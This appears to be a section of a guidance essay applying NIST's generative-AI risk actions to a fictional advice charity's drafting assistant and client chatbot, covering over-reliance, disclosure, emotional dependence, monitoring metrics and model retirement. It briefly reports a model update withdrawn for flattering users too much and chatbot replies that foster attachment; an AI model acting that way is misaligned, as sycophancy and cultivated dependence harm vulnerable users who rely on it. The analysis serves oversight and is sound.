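Most of the trouble at Millbrook will come from arrangements nobody intended. Trainees may send the assistant's letters unread because they assume it knows more than they do, caseworkers may start using Millie during the day because it is faster, and clients may come back for company. A plan that described only the intended configurations would be short enough that people might read it, but it would omit these problems. Each deserves a line in the plan, with an observation that would reveal it, such as a client writing to Millie every night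 for two weeks. An auditor needs these observations to check whether the plan is being followed.

Millbrook will find few examples to copy among large companies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and from another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Only 6% of the top 100 acknowledged over-reliance and unsafe use as a risk, compared with 41% for discrimination. Across the top 1,000, an estimated 1.5% acknowledged over-reliance and unsafe use, with a plausible range from 0.6% to 5.5%.

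A company may acknowledge a risk without managing it, or the reverse. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported taking some action on AI risks, but usually in such vague terms that Saeri and colleagues could not tell which risk the action addressed. The study therefore shows that an outsider would rarely learn from large companies' documents what they do about over-reliance, but it can't show that the companies neglect it.

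### Tests with users and tests of users

NIST suggests in MP-3.4-006 that end users, practitioners and operators take part in prototyping and testing, and that the tests cover scenarios such as crises and ethically sensitive situations. Caseworkers can test the assistant on real past cases, with names removed, at the pace of a normal working day.

Millbrook could test Millie with caseworkers playing clients, but real clients are better testers, provided that they resemble the people who will use Millie, including those who write poorly or in a second language. Caseworkers are available, they know the typical problems, and nobody gets hurt. However, they write clear questions and recognise a wrong answer, and clients often do neither. NIST's advice for such exercises includes informed consent and payment.

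Crisis scenarios are an exception, because Millbrook shouldn't recruit someone in a crisis to test whether its software makes things worse. People who have been through a crisis could write the messages with a crisis worker, who would also judge the replies. Some messages should be indirect, such as one from a client who asks what happens to his tenancy "if I'm not around any more".

Testing has gone wrong if everyone liked the system and Millbrook changed nothing. Even a good test will miss some failures that take time to develop, such as a client becoming attached to Millie or a caseworker no longer looking up deadlines. NIST acknowledges in an appendix that long-term risks are hard to estimate with current methods. It therefore makes sense to launch Millie for a small group first and wait some months before opening it to everyone.

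MP-3.4-004 reads in full, "Delineate human proficiency tests from tests of GAI capabilities." It has two plausible readings. The first is that a model's results on exams designed for people, such as professional licensing exams, don't guarantee that it is reliable in that profession, which NIST warns about in the same appendix. So if the vendor says its model passed the exam for welfare advisers, Millbrook should still test it on deadlines. The second is that a good score for the model is no evidence that the people using it are competent. NIST's placement of the action under MAP 3.4, which concerns the proficiency of operators, suggests this reading.

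Millbrook should follow both. Suppose it gives a caseworker 50 past cases. The assistant alone gets 45 right. The caseworker alone gets 40 right, including 4 of the 5 that the assistant gets wrong. She then sees the assistant's answers, may change her own, and finishes with 45 right. Her score has risen by five, but if her 45 right answers are the same 45 as the assistant's, she has given up four correct answers, and her review has taken time without correcting any of the assistant's errors. Millbrook would only discover this by keeping all three sets of answers. The exercise may also overstate how well she does at her desk, where she will see the assistant's draft before she has formed a view.

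The test should be about benefits law. In its Playbook entry for MAP 3.4, NIST writes that experts such as physicians will probably not need to know machine learning, and that the challenge is to use the expertise they already have. This is hard to reconcile with Section 2.7 of the Profile, where NIST attributes experts' aversion to AI to their ignorance of it. The Playbook is more convincing here, because a caseworker catches a wrong deadline by knowing the right one.

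### Telling people about the AI

In MP-5.1-003, NIST cautiously suggests that organisations "consider" disclosing the use of generative AI to end users, taking into account the purpose, context, risk, audience and how often to disclose it.

The purpose should come first because it determines most of the rest. For Millie, the purpose is to prevent clients from believing they are talking to a person, so Millbrook should tell them before the first message that Millie is automated. This also fits GV-5.1-002, under which organisations document interactions with the system for users before they begin. Millie's human name undermines this disclosure, and "Millbrook's automated assistant" would need less explaining.

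The case for disclosing AI use is weaker for letters that a caseworker has checked. A client may want to know, and would reasonably feel deceived if she found out later, but a label could lead her to discount a correct letter. In the experiments by Zhang and Gosline and by Zhu and colleagues, labels mostly raised ratings of texts that people believed a human had written. Those raters were judging texts and had no adviser whose honesty they cared about, so the results are weak evidence about trust in Millbrook. If Millbrook does disclose, it should tell the client what she can do in response, such as asking a second caseworker to check the letter.

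The hardest question is how often to repeat the disclosure. A reminder every half hour is easy to program and audit, and it reaches people who skipped the first notice. But it gives no new information to attached users who may already know they are talking to an AI, as some of the heavy users in the study by Manoli and colleagues did. For these users, a reminder might interrupt a long session and prompt them to go to bed, or it might make a lonely person think again about being alone. Millbrook can't assume that more reminders are safer, and should watch how users respond to them in the small first launch.

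It could instead give reminders when a mistaken belief would do harm. If a client writes "so you'll tell my landlord?", Millie should answer that it is software, that it can't contact anyone, and that a caseworker will be in at nine. The client then learns what he has to do, which he would not learn from a general notice.

Whatever Millbrook chooses, it can check whether the disclosure worked. MP-3.4-001 suggests evaluating whether users accurately understand where content comes from. After a test conversation, Millbrook can ask clients who or what answered them and what will happen next. If several expect a call from Millie in the morning, the notice has failed, even if it was displayed prominently.

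## Measuring reliance and attachment, and acting on the results

NIST gives no metric or threshold for any of the five failures. For systems in use, it mostly suggests things to monitor, such as the outcomes of human-AI configurations (MP-3.4-005), performance in real-world scenarios (MS-4.2-002), and when people overrule the system (MS-4.2-004, which lacks the risk tag). An organisation has to decide for itself what to count and what number would be bad.

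### Counting the errors people accept

This calculation is an illustration, not NIST's method. Suppose a senior caseworker at Millbrook checks 1,000 of the assistant's drafts against the benefit rules, without knowing what her colleagues did with them. She finds 900 correct and 100 wrong. Her colleagues had accepted 855 of the correct drafts, so under-reliance is 45 out of 900, or 5%. They had also accepted 40 of the 100 wrong drafts, so over-reliance is 40%.

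Millbrook's software could also have calculated an acceptance rate of 89.5% and an override rate of 10.5% without anyone checking a draft. Neither rate is much use alone. A team would have the same rates whether it rejected all 100 wrong drafts and only 5 correct ones, or accepted all 100 wrong drafts and rejected 105 correct ones. An override log also omits errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones Millbrook most needs to find.

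In MS-4.2-004, NIST suggests examining whether overrides are linked to content provenance. For this risk, checking whether each override was right is more useful. If overrides double after the vendor updates the model, the drafts may have got worse or the caseworkers may have become more suspicious, and the only way to tell is to check the drafts.

The check has to be fairly large. With 100 wrong drafts, the 95% interval for over-reliance runs from about 31% to 50%. If the senior caseworker had checked only 200 drafts and found 20 wrong, 8 of them accepted, over-reliance would still be 40%, but the interval would run from about 22% to 61%, too wide for Millbrook to tell a real improvement from luck. A more accurate assistant makes this harder, because at a 2% error rate she would have to read about 5,000 drafts to find 100 wrong ones.

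*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-4, lists this problem, the lack of reliable correct answers to compare outputs against, as a general barrier to monitoring. Millbrook could get around it by planting known errors in some drafts and stopping those letters before they go out. That is much cheaper, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and caseworkers who know about the exercise may check more carefully than usual.

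Millbrook also has to decide what counts as accepting an error. Because caseworkers edit drafts, an error should count as accepted only if it was still in the letter that went out. Omissions should count too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A client can lose money because a draft leaves out a benefit they could claim, even if every sentence in the draft is true.

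Some signs of heavy reliance are easier to measure than the count and can show where to look. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that researchers had seeded with plausible false information. People who relied on it heavily often copied whole paragraphs, skipped the step of understanding the task, and accepted false information even after hesitating. Millbrook could look for copied paragraphs in its logs. But a caseworker may copy a paragraph because she has read it and it is right, so these signs can't replace the count.

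### Deciding whether a check is worth it

Suppose Millbrook now requires caseworkers to look up the relevant rule before they open a draft. In the next 1,000 drafts, with the same mix, accepted errors fall from 40 to 20, but rejected correct drafts rise from 45 to 90. Millbrook has accepted 20 fewer errors but rejected 45 more correct drafts. Leaving aside the extra work of the check itself, this is worthwhile only if accepting an error does more than 45 ÷ 20 = 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a correct draft.

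If a needless rewrite takes twenty minutes, the break-even point is 45 minutes of staff time per error avoided. That is not long to spend preventing a mistake that could make someone lose her home. But if the check takes two minutes per draft, it adds 2,000 minutes, or another 100 minutes per error avoided, for a total of nearly two and a half hours. Millbrook would probably still spend that long to avoid an error in a letter about an eviction, but not in one that confirms an appointment.

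The halving of errors in this example is an assumption. Researchers have tested several ways to reduce over-reliance, and the results are mixed.

Psychologists call a compulsory step of this kind cognitive forcing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version from a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people are given the same information as the AI and must make their own prediction before they see its output. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Millbrook's step would be similar, but looking up a rule takes less effort than writing the whole answer.

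Appropriate reliance means taking good advice as well as refusing bad advice, so reducing over-reliance is only part of the aim. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. They answered each question alone, then saw a language model's advice, modified by one of three interventions, and answered again. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Whenever Millbrook tests a change, it should therefore report how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

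Another approach is to withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this helps on the whole but increases false negatives, where people miss things they should have caught. Millbrook's software does something similar when it leaves the appeal deadline blank. A caseworker could forget to fill it in, so the software should not send a letter until the field is filled in.

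Telling people how uncertain the AI is can increase their reliance on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for the relations asserted in an answer, and for the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more overall. Marking relations made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty display instead. If the assistant highlights two doubtful words in a letter, a caseworker may assume everything else has been checked.

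The evidence on explanations is also divided. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and visual explanations did not prevent the harm. A highlighted region of a scan may not be easy to check, whereas a caseworker can compare a quoted rule with the official text in a minute.

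Sources look more promising. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which people over-relied less on answers that listed sources. But in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who saw support in a source gave up their own answers more often, whether those were right or wrong. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time with such support and 34% without it. So the assistant should link to the exact paragraph of a rule, which is quicker to check than a forty-page guide that looks relevant.

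Training has a weaker record than its popularity suggests. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those given a version with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those given a version without them. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that the errors still affected people who had taken it.

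An experiment with students, summarised in The Prompt Index's *Why We Still Trust AI Too Much*, compared people with and without training. Half of ChatGPT's suggestions on maths puzzles were deliberately wrong, and students accepted 52.1% of the wrong ones. Training about the system's limits did not significantly reduce that share, but it made students ignore more of the correct suggestions. This resembles what happened after the Millbrook director's stern warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which is a narrower goal. Telling caseworkers that the assistant got 3 of 60 drafts on rent arrears wrong last month, and 14 of 40 on disability benefits, at least shows them which drafts to check more closely.

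Warning labels seem to do even less. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which the warnings failed. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a research review also found them a potentially weak safeguard in chatbots that organisations offer as advisers. In MS-2.8-004, NIST suggests testing whether user instructions are adequate. Given these findings, Millbrook should do more than ask caseworkers whether they understood the instruction to check entitlements. It should give them a draft with a wrong entitlement and see whether they check.

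### Logging human-like features

Millie needs different measures, because no caseworker accepts or rejects its answers. In MS-2.5-004, its most specific action on anthropomorphization, NIST suggests documenting instances in the interface, such as human images and mentions of human feelings. For Millie, the first entry would be its name. Millbrook could then run the same 50 scripted conversations each month and count the replies that describe Millie as having feelings, a body or a life outside the chat. It should repeat the test after every model update, since the vendor can change the wording of Millie's replies without changing the interface.

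The count will need some judgment. "I missed you yesterday" goes beyond ordinary politeness, but "I'm sorry to hear that" does not, and a chatbot that responded to news of a death with a list of forms would be worse. Even a perfect log would cover only what Millie does, while the risk concerns what clients come to believe or feel.

Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should examine how an interaction affects the user. They suggest panels that judge a reply by its likely psychological impact rather than by whether people prefer it. For example, Millie could answer the widower with warm reassurance every night, or with slightly less warmth and a question about whether he has spoken to his sister. Ordinary raters might prefer the first reply, while a bereavement counsellor might think the second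 would serve him better. The paper is conceptual and has no data, so it is still unknown whether such panels can predict what happens to users.

### Recognising dependence

NIST doesn't define "emotional entanglement", but researchers have begun to describe and measure related kinds of dependence. The LLM-D12 scale separates depending on a language model to get tasks done from depending on it emotionally. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead look for signs of over-reliance in conversations. They argue that no particular amount of emotional support is too much, and that reliance becomes a problem when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the person's autonomy. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours related to emotional over-reliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm.

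Keeping the two lists apart is the most useful part of the design. Nguyen and colleagues applied them to 114 conversations donated by adults from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, excluding role-play. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of conversations but visible harm in only 10.5%. The second figure may be too low because it misses harm that people never mentioned to the chatbot. Still, a service that treated every such behaviour as an emergency would mostly interrupt people who showed no sign of harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring and compounding patterns instead of single messages.

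Millbrook could not adopt the list unchanged. The most common behaviour on it was sharing one's private life, and another was trusting the chatbot's personal advice. On a companion app, these may be early signs of dependence. But clients of an advice service have to explain their debts to get any help, and Millbrook wants them to trust correct advice.

Open-source language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours to the researchers' satisfaction, but completely missed returning compulsively and saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people. Those two behaviours describe the widower almost exactly. They were also the rarest in the data, with one and five instances, so the models were tested on very few examples of them. Millbrook can detect compulsive return without a language model, because the widower's login times will show that he writes every night.

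The detectors would also raise many false alarms in real use. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the true cases in such a set, and 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one message in a hundred shows the behaviour, only about 27% of the same detector's alarms will be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads a caseworker to read the conversation, but not if it locks the client out. Either way, clients should know that Millbrook scans their messages for signs of distress, which some will reasonably dislike.

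### Why satisfied users can mislead

In MG-4.1-003, NIST suggests that organisations evaluate the use of sentiment analysis, software that estimates whether people's messages are positive or negative. This could show that Millie is confusing or rude, but it is a poor guide to attachment because an attached user may be delighted. One woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told her chatbot that she would always love it and was grateful for its help through the hardest times of her life. Her messages would have scored as a success, even though the researchers coded signs of dependency in the same relationship.

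Negative messages can also mislead. The same woman expressed despair after the chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she could not afford one. The suggestion was reasonable, and an organisation that tuned its chatbot to avoid such reactions might end up with one that never refers anyone to a human. Her despair still called for a response, perhaps the name of a free service.

Surveys have a different bias. Rao and colleagues quote a participant in a NIST workshop who warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. The widower would probably not fill one in, and if he did, he would give Millie the top rating. Millbrook would learn more by asking a sample of regular users how they sleep, whom they talked to last week, and what they would do if Millie were unavailable for a month.

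NIST has not yet provided a better method. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers to describe six kinds of monitoring. One is "human factors", meaning how people interact with a system. It made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which they think could mean that researchers have neglected it. They report gaps in knowledge about who uses AI systems, what those users intend, and how their behaviour changes over time. Workshop participants asked how to monitor anthropomorphization and flattery, but Rao and colleagues don't answer the question. NIST also lists how often to monitor as an open question. An auditor therefore can't fault Millbrook for departing from a standard method, but can ask why it chose its own.

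### Retiring a system people are attached to

NIST suggests two actions for when an organisation switches a system off. The first is to consider users' emotional entanglement, along with other factors such as data security (GV-1.7-002). The second is to have a communication plan that covers the reasons, workarounds, alternatives, the removal of access and whom to contact (MG-2.4-001).

OpenAI has withdrawn the same model from ChatGPT twice, and the withdrawals are a good test of both. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and, with no real warning, removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5's tone warmer, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

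On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and pointed to new settings for the warmth and enthusiasm of later models. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead with the removal.

The first withdrawal did almost nothing that MG-2.4-001 suggests. The second did much better, giving users a reason, a date and an alternative. But fifteen days' notice is short for someone who talks to the model every evening, and NIST suggests no minimum. Averages are also a bad basis for this decision. At ChatGPT's size, the 0.1% figure probably meant hundreds of thousands of people, and those who had stayed with an old model for months were presumably among the most attached.

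GV-1.7-002 is harder to test because organisations need only "consider" entanglement to meet it, and a single meeting would be enough. An auditor should ask for a record of which users were likely to be attached, how the organisation knew, and what it changed as a result.

OpenAI may have been right to withdraw GPT-4o despite the protests. In April 2025 the company had rolled back an update to the model because it flattered users too much, and some of what people loved about GPT-4o may have been bad for them. Entanglement is sometimes a reason to withdraw a system, but it is also a reason to do so carefully, because even a justified withdrawal can harm users if it is handled carelessly. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the shutdown of Soulmate, another companion app, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

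An ordinary update can also feel like a loss. One person in their study complained to a chatbot that it had stopped sending messages, gifts and poems. NIST's two actions cover deactivation and don't clearly apply to a change like that. Millbrook should still apply them when its vendor replaces the model behind Millie, and should ask for a notice period in the contract.

If Millbrook decides to close Millie, it could announce the date two months ahead and shorten the service's hours gradually. Millie should not say that it will miss anyone. A notice on the screen is not enough for the few clients who write most nights, so a caseworker should ring them before the notice goes up. The widower may not want to talk to her, but she should still give him the time and place of a bereavement group, and ring again after the service has closed.
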